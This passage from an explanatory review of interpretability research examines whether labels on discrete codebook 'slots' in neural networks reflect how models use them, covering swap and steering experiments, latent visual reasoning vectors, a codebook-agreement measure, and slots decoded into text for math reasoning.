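Swapping the slot in only one feed-forward layer, or the slots in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The researchers conclude that the state is stored mainly across several feed-forward layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so when one layer passes on the new state, the others can still pass on the old one. A researcher who tested only one slot might have concluded that the model doesn't use it. The swap supports the label for a group of slots that act together.

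The model in this test, which has the clearest slots in the study, had also lost much of its ability to follow the machine. It produced valid transitions 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the same model without codebooks. Selecting 128 slots at a time raised the figure to 95.82%, but each slot was then only one of 128 terms in a sum.

### Steering a language model

Language has no list of true states, so Tamkin and colleagues had to find the slots' meanings by reading their inputs. They used a one-layer model trained on children's stories and a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, both with eight selected slots per attention head.

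The slot that may fire on "the" next to "quarrel" is in the story model and fires around fighting. The paper's printed examples also show it firing on "quarrel". If "the" comes before "quarrel", the slot must be responding to earlier text, because the model hasn't yet received the next word. The researchers suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. If so, an intervention at "quarrel" could miss where the information is stored.

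To compare slots with neurons, the researchers collected slots with simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a regular expression (a text-matching rule) for each pattern. They measured each slot's precision, the share of its hits that matched the rule, and searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. On average, the slots' precision was more than 30% higher than the neurons'.

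This comparison favours the slots, because the researchers selected slots that looked interpretable and then wrote rules to fit them. They acknowledge a possible bias and argue that searching every neuron for the best match reduces it. They give the number of neurons as 410 million, but that seems to be the number of parameters, and the model has far fewer neurons. A fairer test would choose the patterns first and then search for both the best slot and the best neuron for each.

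The steering experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers looked for slots that fire on more than half of the tokens in some text, then kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They activated these slots at every token while the model generated text. In the milder version, they replaced the weakest of the eight selected slots in each affected head with the topic slots. In the stronger version, they replaced all eight with copies of one topic slot. The table shows the percentage of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic.

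| Topic | No steering | Weakest slots replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

In the story model, the milder version raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The topic often didn't appear until several words in, at a point where it fitted the story. With the football slots active, the Wikipedia model continued "The war was fought" with a passage about an American football team.

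Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the number of texts mentioning football rises from 3 to 19 and then to 38, far more than chance could explain. The number mentioning films rises from 11 to 17 with the milder version, which could easily be chance.

General damage to the model wouldn't make it write about dragons, so these slots evidently influence the topic. The experiment doesn't establish how narrow that influence is. The researchers counted a text as about football if it contained any of several words, including "player", "goal" and "league", and as about video games if it contained "game". Slots for sport in general could therefore pass the football test. Recording how often the football slots also raise mentions of games, films and songs would show how specific those slots are.

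Steering towards football also used slots in groups, 18 in the milder version and 8 in the stronger one, so the result doesn't establish what any one slot does. Because the researchers forced the slots on at every token, the result shows what they can do but not how much the model relies on them when it writes about football unprompted. To test that, researchers could remove the slots while the model processes ordinary football articles and measure how its predictions change.

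These conclusions apply to the model with codebooks, which differs from the original. When the researchers froze the Wikipedia model and trained only the codebooks, its next-token accuracy was 31.22%, compared with 46.16% when they trained both. The network evidently had to change to work with slots.

Garg et al. and Yu et al. later built their codebooks beside a language model instead of inside it, and tested slots by removing their directions from the model's vectors. A separate codebook leaves the original model intact, but that model never receives a slot, so the test can only show whether it uses the direction of the slot's vector.

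### Contents that hardly affect the answer

More recent work on models that reason about images shows that what an internal vector appears to contain can differ greatly from how the model uses it. Before answering a question about a picture, these models produce a few internal vectors in place of words, between a start marker and an end marker. Many researchers had assumed that these vectors hold visual evidence.

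Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, call the positions of these vectors "latent slots". The vectors are continuous rather than entries in a codebook, so the results apply to codebooks only by analogy.

The researchers tested three training methods, each at two stages, on four sets of questions that require close inspection of an image. They designed one of the methods, MVH, to give the sketchpad idea its best chance. It trains the vectors to match summaries of image regions and of details relevant to the question.

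Replacing the vectors with zeros, random values or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of the six models. That is small compared with the accuracy itself, but it could be most of the method's benefit, because the six models were only 0.7 to 2.8 points more accurate on average than models with the corresponding ordinary training.

Guo and colleagues therefore also looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with the latent vectors and markers but got wrong without them. With only the two markers, most of the MVH models and those trained with a method called ILVR still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. One model trained with the third method, Monet, was an exception. For most of the models, the gain hardly depended on the latent vectors between the markers.

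In the first of two further tests with real vectors, the researchers hid the image and supplied the vectors that the model had produced while the image was visible. One MVH model had an accuracy of 0.845 with the image, 0.228 without it, and only 0.276 with the vectors in its place. The vectors recovered 7.8% of the lost accuracy, although the researchers consider this estimate imprecise because few examples were usable.

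In the second experiment, they inserted vectors from one question while the model answered another. The model gave the other question's answer 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison with guessing is not very informative, because a model that ignored the inserted vectors and answered correctly would also stay below 25%. A better baseline is how often the model gives the same wrong answer without the swap.

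A null result needs evidence that the test could have detected an effect, and the markers provide some. Setting their vectors to zero lowered accuracy by 0.585 in one MVH model and 0.651 in one ILVR model. On one set of questions, nearly all runs of these two models got stuck producing latent vectors. The same change had almost no effect on three of the other four models, so the markers don't explain the gain in every model. The positions may still help by giving the model more computation or by focusing its attention on part of the image.

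A vector's similarity to visual content doesn't show that the model retrieves that content from it. The vectors in the first-stage ILVR model were the closest to the model's own representations of image patches, with a similarity above 0.50, yet changing them hardly affected its answers.

Whether codebook slots can fail in the same way depends on what other information the later computation receives. Guo and colleagues note that their models could still use the whole image while answering, and that designs with a stricter bottleneck might behave differently. A VQ-VAE has such a bottleneck because its decoder receives only codebook vectors. Replacing all of them with noise would destroy the picture, although a single slot could still be redundant.

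In many other designs, information can also reach the output without passing through the slots. The decoder of CLVQ-VAE also receives the encoder's original vectors, and a memory table only adds to what a language model has already computed. Even a slot with perfectly consistent inputs may therefore have no effect on the output. For Lngram v2, Zheng and colleagues compared benchmark scores with and without the memory. This comparison tests the table as a whole and can't confirm the label of a single slot.

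### When the encoder and decoder divide the space differently

A label from retrieval describes which vectors the encoder sends to a slot, but the decoder may treat those vectors differently. Suppose vectors lie on a line, and the encoder's boundary between water and grass is at 0, while the decoder switches from drawing water to drawing grass at 0.5. If 20% of the vectors fall between 0 and 0.5, the encoder and decoder agree on 80% of the vectors.

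Hayashi (2026), in *Lost and Found in Translation*, turns this into a measure called codebook agreement:

A = Pr[c_enc(Z) = c_dec(Z)]

Z is a vector drawn from the encoder's output over the whole dataset. Its code number is c_enc(Z) under the encoder's division of the space and c_dec(Z) under the decoder's division. A full table of how often a vector with encoder number i has decoder number j also shows which codes the decoder confuses.

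The measure is mainly for variational autoencoders, whose vectors are continuous, so the researcher has to define both divisions. Hayashi makes the encoder's division by clustering its vectors. For the decoder's division, he decodes each vector and every cluster centre, then assigns the vector to the cluster whose centre gives the most similar output. The two divisions agree on a vector from cluster 3 if its output is most similar to that of cluster 3's centre.

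Statistics on how often each code occurs can't reveal a mismatch. Suppose two codes are each used half the time. In one network the decoder reads 1 as 1 and 2 as 2, and in another it reads 1 as 2 and 2 as 1. Both networks have the same counts, the same entropy and one bit of mutual information between the two sides, but agreement is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Hayashi proves that such pairs of networks exist for any number of codes that is two or more.

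The table gives the agreement he measured. The figures are averages over five training runs, except the last, which comes from a single run.

| Data | Network | Codes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images of digits | Variational autoencoder | 10 | 0.700 |
| Wine measurements | Variational autoencoder | 3 | 0.865 |
| Breast cancer measurements | Variational autoencoder | 2 | 0.902 |
| Two interlocking half-moons | Variational autoencoder | 2 | 0.522 |
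| MNIST, larger images of digits | Variational autoencoder | 10 | 0.784 |
| MNIST | VQ-VAE | 10 | 1.000 |

For the half-moons, agreement is barely above the 0.5 that two equally common codes would reach by chance. The encoder of a variational autoencoder gives each input a distribution of possible vectors. Hayashi found an agreement of 0.994 when he used only the centre of each distribution, so checking only the centres would miss nearly all the disagreement.

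A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee high agreement either. In three long runs on artificial data, reconstruction error had made about 70% of its total improvement when agreement had made only 3% to 9% of its. Agreement eventually reached at least 0.97 in these runs, but shorter runs on the first four datasets in the table didn't show this late rise.

Hayashi also derives a limit on disagreement:

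a ln(a / b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)) ≤ Δ

Here a = 1 − A is the rate of disagreement, and b is the same rate for vectors drawn from the distribution that the decoder implies for each input. Δ is the average divergence between that distribution and the encoder's. In a small artificial model, the limit allowed up to 48.2% disagreement, and the actual rate was 17.8%. On MNIST, b was 0.094 and the estimate of Δ was about 10.8. Total disagreement would make the left side ln(1 / 0.094), or about 2.4, which is below 10.8, so the limit did not rule out any rate of disagreement.

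The VQ-VAE's perfect score follows almost automatically from its design. This network represents a whole image with one slot, and its decoder receives exactly that slot's vector. The output for an image in slot 3 is therefore identical to the output for slot 3, and the two sides can disagree only if different slots produce indistinguishable pictures. The score shows that the ten outputs differ, but not that any of them has a meaning a person could name. Hayashi says he uses "semantics" only for the correspondence between the two sides.

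A typical VQ-VAE represents an image with a grid of slots, so a single slot has no fixed output. To see how slot 17 affects the output, a researcher could insert it at one position in many images and describe what changes. If its inputs show water and inserting it usually adds water, the input and output labels match. If inserting it adds blue to one picture and a horizontal edge to another, the input label is a poor guide to how the model uses the slot.

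### Translating slots into text

A trained decoder can also turn slots into sentences. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* for slots that replace a language model's written reasoning. These slots come from a codebook of 10,000 slots, unlike the latent vectors that Guo and colleagues tested.

The method first renders written solutions to mathematics problems as images of text. An encoder compresses each image into a short sequence of vectors, and a codebook replaces each vector with its nearest slot. A separate decoder learns to rebuild the written solution from the slots. The language model then learns to produce slot numbers, followed by the answer, from a problem. On one set of school problems, a model with 4 billion parameters used 6.5 slots on average and answered 63.3% correctly. The same model used 127 tokens with written steps and answered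 81.2% correctly.

In one example, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 an hour for five more. The decoder's text gives the calculations 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, but attributes the first to someone called Ethan. The decoder receives the slots but not the problem, so the numbers 40, 10, 5 and 12 almost certainly come from the slots. "Ethan" presumably comes from the decoder, which has learned what such solutions usually look like. The decoder could also have worked out that 40 × 10 is 400 without getting the answer from the slots.

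Chang and colleagues regard such errors as inconsequential because the mathematical logic is right. Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. In the problem, a man runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The decoded text changes metres to miles and gives 180 as the distance of one sprint, when it is the distance for one day. It also multiplies 3 by 60 and then by 3, whereas the reference solution multiplies 3 by 3 and then by 60. The slots may encode the order used in the decoded text, or the decoder may have produced its own steps to reach 540.

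The training procedure encourages slots that decode into useful text. In its last stage, a second language model receives the problem and the decoded text, and the first model gets a reward if the second gives the right answer. Removing this reward lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 59.6%. But the second model can solve some problems without the text, so the reward doesn't guarantee that the text describes what the first model computed.

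A researcher can find out what the decoder supplies on its own by giving it random slots, or slots from a different problem, and noting which details still appear. To test whether the language model reads the slots the same way the decoder does, the researcher has to change them. In Eliza's case, the researcher could replace slots until the decoded text has an overtime rate of $10 instead of $12, then let the language model continue from the altered sequence. If the model's use of the slots matches the decoded text, its answer should change from $460 to $450.

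Even then, the text would describe the whole sequence. Each solution has about six slots, so one slot may contribute to several steps, and its contribution may depend on the other slots. One could replace one slot at a time in many solutions and compare the text before and after to see whether any part of the change is consistent enough to serve as that slot's label.
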